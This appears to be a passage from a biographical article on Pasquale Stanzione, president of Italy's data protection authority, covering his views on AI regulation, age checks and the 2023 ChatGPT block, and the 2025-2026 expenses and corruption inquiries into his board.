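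Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the records to a software company. Under the narrower definition, the company might not have to follow the GDPR for those records if it could not connect the codes to patients. This would save it paperwork and make medical research easier. But patients would lose their rights against the company, and someone who later combined the records with other data might still identify them. The European Data Protection Board, to which the Garante belongs, opposed the narrower definition in February 2026.

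Stanzione had already discussed simplification in his evidence to Parliament on digital public services, *Audizione del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (Stanzione, 2025). He accepted digitalisation as the main way of simplifying administration and presented data protection as a guarantee of security and a means for citizens to take part. People are more likely to use an online health record if they trust that their employer will not see it. This supports keeping the protections while removing unnecessary procedures. It does not settle which procedures are unnecessary, which is the hard part of the omnibus debate.

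He has also asked for a new power to block "nudification" sites, which use AI to turn photographs of clothed people into realistic naked images. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the company behind one such service, Clothoff, to stop using the data of people in Italy. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands. Such an order works well against a firm like OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect and wants Italian customers, but an obscure operator abroad can ignore it.

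A blocking power would require Italian internet providers to stop their customers from opening the site. Determined users could get round the block with a virtual private network, and operators could move to new addresses. The block would still deter casual users, such as a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate. Italy made it a crime in 2025 to spread harmful deepfakes without the victim's consent, but a prosecution comes after the image has circulated. The main danger is that a body able to block sites quickly might block lawful ones by mistake, so the power would need a narrow definition and a fast appeal to a judge.

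### Age checks and children's autonomy

In October 2026 Stanzione gave evidence to Parliament on age checks and children's autonomy, a subject close to his early theory that minors should decide personal matters as soon as they can understand them. Italy's law on AI now sets the same age limit, fourteen, as its rule on consent to online services.

Since September 2025, children under fourteen in Italy have needed their parents' consent to use AI systems, while those aged fourteen to seventeen can consent to the use of their own data if they receive information they can understand. This gives adolescents considerable autonomy and is easier to reconcile with Stanzione's theory than a ban on social media or chatbots until eighteen would be. It gives less autonomy to a twelve-year-old who wants to ask a chatbot about something she cannot discuss with her parents.

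Age checks also create a problem for data protection, because to exclude children a site has to check adults too. If everyone had to upload an identity card, the site would hold a list of names together with what each person looked at. Italy's rules for pornographic sites are meant to avoid this by having a separate body confirm that a user is over eighteen. The site never receives the user's identity, and the separate body does not find out which site the proof is for. This protects privacy much better, though it still depends on adults not lending their proof of age to children.

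### The cost to innovation

The ChatGPT order drew the main objection to his approach. Salvini, by then deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate and warned that it could damage innovation and business. Italian companies lost access to ChatGPT before the Garante had finished its investigation, while their competitors in France and Germany could still use it.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, which supports the complaint about disruption but gives little reason to think that the order did lasting damage to these programmers. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, which suggests that the order protected people less than it appeared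 to.

Stanzione answers that regulation and innovation can support each other. In 2023 he asked for a statute meant to promote the development of new technologies as far as possible, and in his 2025 evidence he treated data protection as part of Europe's digital strategy. The outcome of the ChatGPT case partly supports his view. Italians regained access to the service after four weeks, with clearer information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. The new age check was much weaker, since users only had to declare their age.

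This answer is most convincing for rules that companies know in advance and can build into a product. It is less convincing for an urgent order, which immediately burdens users as well as the company. To defend such an order, Stanzione has to show that waiting until the investigation ended would have done more harm. The case for acting immediately was fairly strong for children, since OpenAI made no attempt to keep them out. It was weaker for the data already used in training, because a temporary block in Italy could not remove that data from the model.

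## The dispute over his presidency and his present position

Stanzione and the three other members elected in 2020 have been under criminal investigation since January 2026 over the board's spending and its treatment of companies it supervised. He denies wrongdoing and has refused to resign.

### From a fine to a criminal inquiry

The dispute grew out of a fine on RAI, Italy's public broadcaster. In December 2024 its investigative programme *Report* played a recording of a private conversation in which Gennaro Sangiuliano, then minister of culture, and his wife discussed blocking a consultancy contract. Italian law lets journalists use personal data without consent if the data are essential to a story of public interest. RAI argued that viewers could judge the wife's influence on the minister only by hearing how insistent she was. The Garante decided that playing the whole recording was useful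 to the story but not indispensable, and on 23 October 2025 it fined RAI €150,000.

That day *Report*'s presenter, Sigfrido Ranucci, said at the European Parliament that somebody was "arming" the Garante to punish the programme and that the authority seemed to act for the government. Stanzione replied the next day in Garante Privacy's *Dichiarazione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* (2025). He called the remarks unprecedented in their seriousness and said they might look like an attempt to influence the board, which had yet to decide two complaints about *Report*.

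Pace's *Controversy over the Garante della Privacy* describes three episodes that the programme then devoted to the board. The first, on 26 October, showed Agostino Ghiglia entering the headquarters of Brothers of Italy the day before the vote on the fine. *Report* alleged that he had met Arianna Meloni, the prime minister's sister and a senior figure in the party. Ghiglia said that he had gone to see a newspaper editor and had only greeted her. He sent the programme a formal warning, alleging that it had obtained his messages illegally, but it broadcast the second episode on 2 November. The third, on 9 November, covered the board's expenses, conflicts of interest and a fine on Meta, Facebook's owner.

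*Report* also questioned Stanzione's relations with the family of Sangiuliano's lawyers and with Link Campus University, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025). A close tie to the lawyers would raise the question of whether he should have recused himself from the case against RAI.

Elly Schlein, leader of the PD, and Giuseppe Conte, leader of the Five Star Movement, called for the whole board to go. Brothers of Italy said it would welcome the dissolution of any authority appointed by the left. Stanzione replied on RAI's main television news that the board would not resign.

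His own staff soon made the same demand. On 4 November the authority's new secretary general, Angelo Fanizza, had asked its IT department for employees' emails and records of their network access, apparently to find out who was leaking to *Report*. When the head of IT security told the staff, they met and unanimously demanded that the board resign. Fanizza resigned instead. The board said it had known nothing of his request, but *Report* broadcast a recording in which he said he had not acted on his own initiative. Ghiglia said the board had ordered an inquiry into the leak, to be conducted lawfully. Both men could be telling the truth, but the episode damaged an authority that tells other employers how far they may monitor their workers.

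On 15 January 2026 Italy's financial police, the Guardia di Finanza, searched the authority's offices. The Rome prosecutors were investigating all four members for alleged embezzlement (*peculato*) and corruption. Guido Scorza resigned within days. The Court of Auditors, which can order officials to repay losses they have caused to public funds, was making its own inquiries. By June it had formally notified the members of a claim over their 2021 expenses.

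### The accusers' case

The accusers allege that the board spent public money on its members' comfort and was lenient with companies for improper reasons. *Report* found that expense claims rose from about €20,000 in 2021 to €400,000 in 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Italy’s privacy watchdog hit by probe into alleged corruption*. The claims included business-class flights on short routes, hotels above the permitted standard, and hairdressing, fitness and spa services paid for with the authority's card.

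Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026) reports that a 2023 mission to Japan cost about €80,000, nearly half of it for flights. It also reports that members who lived outside Rome stayed in five-star hotels, and that the bills included flowers and drinks. The authority allegedly reimbursed some of Stanzione's purchases from Feroci, a well-known Roman butcher. Fanizza reportedly told investigators that he had found only vague notes about "ready meals", without complete receipts.

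Another allegation concerns the flat in central Rome, in Piazza della Pigna, that Stanzione has in addition to his home in Salerno. According to investigators cited in Cimmarusti's *Searches at the Garante della Privacy*, the rent rose, or was about to rise, from €2,900 to €3,700 a month. Brussels Signal also reports a claim that nobody formally told the authority about the new rent. A company owned by Stanzione's relatives reportedly runs a bed and breakfast nearby, and investigators are examining whether it was connected to the authority's reimbursements. Prosecutors also allege that the authority's members used an official car privately.

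The corruption allegation is more serious. Prosecutors say the board found irregularities in how ITA Airways, Italy's national airline, monitored communications and kept its data protection records, but imposed a purely formal sanction at most. They allege that in return the members received executive cards in the airline's "Volare" loyalty programme, worth €6,000 each. In 2022 and 2023 the airline's data protection officer belonged to E-Lex, a law firm that Scorza had founded and where his wife was still a partner.

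The Meta case involved the largest sum and concerned smart glasses that could film people without their noticing. The Garante's offices proposed a fine of €44 million. In October 2024 Ghiglia met Meta's head of institutional relations in Italy, and the next day the board cut the fine to €12.5 million, according to *Report*'s account in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Garante-Report, clash over Meta glasses*. Two months before that meeting, the board's vice-president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, had warned colleagues that the state would lose the money and that she would not take responsibility.

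Brussels Signal says the fine eventually fell to €1 million, but Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026), an essay by Pietro Paolo Gilardino, says it lapsed because the Garante missed a deadline, which would mean Meta paid nothing. The second account is more likely, since Ranucci also challenged the board to explain why the measure had disappeared.

### Stanzione's defence

Stanzione calls the accusations totally unfounded. In November 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, he described the picture of a board subordinate to the government as a "mystification" meant to discredit the board when its decisions were unwelcome. He said that some decisions had gone in the government's favour and others against it, and that this was what autonomy meant. In his October statement he had claimed more broadly that in more than 28 years the Garante had never taken a decision for any reason except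 the law.

Some evidence supports this. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, was among the critics of the ChatGPT order in 2023. The make-up of the board also weakens the theory that Meloni's party controlled it. Ghiglia and Cerrina Feroni, the two members usually linked to parties now in government, could not have outvoted Stanzione and Scorza, because Stanzione had the deciding vote. This does not rule out a bargain among the four or a mistaken decision on the recording.

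His reported answers on the spending are much less specific. They amount to a general denial, which does not explain why the authority should have paid for meat from a butcher. On the day of the searches he told reporters outside the authority's headquarters that he was "absolutely calm", and he again ruled out resigning. A suspect has good reason not to discuss receipts with reporters, and the Court of Auditors' procedure allows him to answer each item in writing.

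The board has given a fuller answer on Meta, saying that no other European data protection authority had dealt with such a case and that, after long discussion, it had disagreed with its offices about the facts and the law. The offices' figure was only a proposal, so in the board's view the state had never risked losing any money. These points could justify a lower fine, but they do not explain why the fine lapsed.

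### Whether the spending was authorised

2021 is a poor baseline for the rise from €20,000 to €400,000, because pandemic restrictions had stopped much official travel. Expenses would have risen sharply afterwards even under a careful board. The board also had international duties. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and hosted a meeting of members' data protection authorities, which was probably the reason for the trip, and the Garante hosted the same event in Rome in October 2024. None of this explains a spa treatment, and the meeting would justify going to Japan more easily than spending €80,000 on the trip.

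Investigators also calculate, according to Ottopagine, that the costs of the board's activity rose by 46 per cent between 2021 and 2024, an increase of about €776,000 a year. These figures imply starting costs of about €1.7 million, so the total clearly includes much more than expense claims. Cottarelli and Ferraro (2026), in *Le crescenti spese delle Autorità Amministrative Indipendenti*, found that the authority's total spending rose by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 43 per cent for all of Italy's independent authorities. That spending covers the entire organisation, so it is of little help in judging whether Stanzione was entitled to claim for a particular meal.

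The Court of Auditors has so far contested about €11,000, spread over the four members. Many of the items are taxi fares whose receipts allegedly do not show where the member went or why. The sum is small because it covers only 2021, for which the time limit was about to expire. But if *Report*'s total of €20,000 for that year covers the same kinds of expense, the court is contesting more than half of it, and the claims for later years could be far larger.

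The two inquiries apply different tests. The Court of Auditors can order repayment if an official caused a loss deliberately or through gross negligence. For embezzlement, prosecutors have to prove that the official knowingly took public money for private purposes. A member who lost track of his taxi receipts might therefore have to repay the fares without having committed a crime. Ottopagine reports that someone later refunded the hairdressing charges, but repayment does not necessarily end a criminal case.

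The best evidence would be the itemised accounts, read alongside the members' diaries and the authority's rules on expenses. *Report* had asked for records since September 2020, but the Garante had given it only tables of totals for entertainment expenses. In June 2026 the administrative court for Lazio ordered the authority to disclose detailed expenses for 2024, including accounting records and credit card statements, as Punto Informatico reported in *Report può vedere le spese del Garante della privacy*. The judges held that spending from public funds must be traceable even when it meets personal needs connected with the office. This helps both sides a little, because it requires records but accepts that some personal costs can be legitimate, such as a hotel room for a member who lives elsewhere. The court rejected *Report*'s three other requests, and the Garante said it would consider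 appealing the disclosure order.

The main documents for judging the allegation about the flat are the lease and whatever rule entitles a president from outside Rome to housing. The allegation would largely fail if the rule sets a limit and someone with authority approved the higher rent, but it would be much stronger if Stanzione renegotiated the rent privately and passed on the increase.

### Whether a benefit influenced a decision

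Italian law punishes officials who accept a benefit for carrying out their public duties, and punishes them more severely if they accept it for breaching those duties. Prosecutors are considering both offences in the ITA Airways case. A mild sanction does not in itself suggest corruption, since the GDPR allows an authority to reprimand an organisation without fining it. The timing of the cards matters more, and the allegation is much more serious if they arrived while the board was considering the case. If the airline gave them to many senior officials as a courtesy before the case began, the link to the decision is weak, although accepting them from a company the board supervised was still unwise.

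Prosecutors could also compare the decision with how the Garante treated other companies with similar faults. A much lighter result for ITA Airways, against the advice of the offices and with no reason recorded in the file, would support their case. Messages on the phones and computers they seized could also support it.

The evidence against Stanzione personally is thinner in the Meta case. The meeting was Ghiglia's, and the published accounts do not mention any benefit to the president. The fine fell the next day, which is suspicious, but the board had been divided over the case since at least August, when it considered dropping it or sending it to the Irish authority. Drafts and minutes from before the meeting would show whether members were already moving towards a lower figure.

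After the missed deadline, the board may have had no lawful way to keep the fine. In another case involving *Report*, the Court of Cassation held that the Garante's fines are valid only if it respects its time limits, as Maciocchi explained in *Siri-Report case*. Gilardino writes of "silent corruption", meaning that officials can help a company just by working slowly. That is possible, but slow work is also common in overstretched offices. Only a chronology of the case could show who held the file, for how long, and whether anyone warned the board.

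The authority has since fined Meta €805 million in a case about Facebook, according to Garante Privacy's *Facebook*. A fine that large makes it unlikely that the board is generally lenient towards the company. But it is weak evidence about the glasses, because a board under investigation has a strong incentive to look strict.

### Whether the board should have stayed

Under Article 53 of the GDPR, a country may dismiss a member of its data protection authority only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions for the job. An open investigation is not grounds for dismissal. If it were, a government could remove an awkward regulator by arranging a complaint. Meloni said the decision belonged to the board, and the jurist Roberto Zaccaria, a former president of RAI, thought the board could be dissolved only if three of its four members resigned.

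Gilardino argues that this protection has become immunity. The EU's Court of Justice has developed strong rules to protect authorities from governments, but nothing comparable to protect the public from an authority that misbehaves. Criminal law applies only after the damage has been done. Gilardino therefore proposes a European ombudsman to investigate the members' ethics and finances without interfering in their privacy decisions, and compulsory reviews by other countries' authorities, including financial audits. In the meantime, the board's own members are best placed to judge whether it should go.

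"Immunity" is too strong a word, though. The GDPR requires financial control of each authority, as long as it does not affect independence, and in Italy prosecutors, the Court of Auditors and an administrative court have all acted against the board or its members. Gilardino wrote a week after the searches and treated unproven allegations as evidence that the system had failed. The argument is stronger on timing. The Court of Auditors made its claim for 2021 just before the time limit expired, and after a television programme had drawn attention to the expenses. Regular outside audits would have found missing receipts much sooner and protected honest members from suspicion.

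Stanzione replied that "abandoning ship in the storm" would set a dangerous precedent. Ghiglia similarly argued that an independent board cannot resign because a programme has targeted it. Their argument is serious because the pressure began with a broadcaster the board had just fined. If members gave way, other organisations facing a fine would learn that a campaign against the regulator can work. A mass resignation would also have left the authority with no one to take decisions until Parliament elected replacements, which it had done thirteen months late the last time.

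This argument was stronger in early November than it was by the end of the month. The staff who asked the board to resign were not a fined company or a political party, and they had to work with the consequences. Scorza then showed that a member could leave without admitting anything. In *#cosedaexgarante*, a statement on his website, he denied any responsibility for the alleged offences but said that the authority had to be trusted as well as trustworthy. Unlike Stanzione, who had spoken of mystification, he called the journalists' and prosecutors' inquiries right and useful. But he thought it wrong that an inquiry could do so much harm to an authority before anyone had established responsibility.

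Scorza's reasoning is more convincing for a president than for an ordinary member, because the president speaks for the authority. If Stanzione had stepped down as president but kept his seat, he might have met part of the concern without emptying the board. Outsiders could partly judge how much harm his staying has done by checking whether experienced staff have left the authority, whether complaints to it have fallen, and whether companies have used the investigation to challenge its decisions in court. A final finding of serious misconduct would largely settle the matter, since the GDPR would then allow his removal.

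### His position in December 2026

Stanzione is still president, and the board has kept working with three members. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026) lists him, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia as taking part. He also presided over the 14 July meeting that adopted Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), on the draft decree about AI. Scorza's seat had been empty for nearly six months when Stanzione asked Parliament in July to fill it. Unless Parliament has done so since, the board still has three members.

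The last reported step in either inquiry is the Court of Auditors' claim of June 2026. There is no public report that prosecutors have charged Stanzione or that a judge has dismissed the case against him. The proposal to require a three-fifths vote for future members has not led to any reported change in the law. Stanzione's term ends on 29 July 2027.
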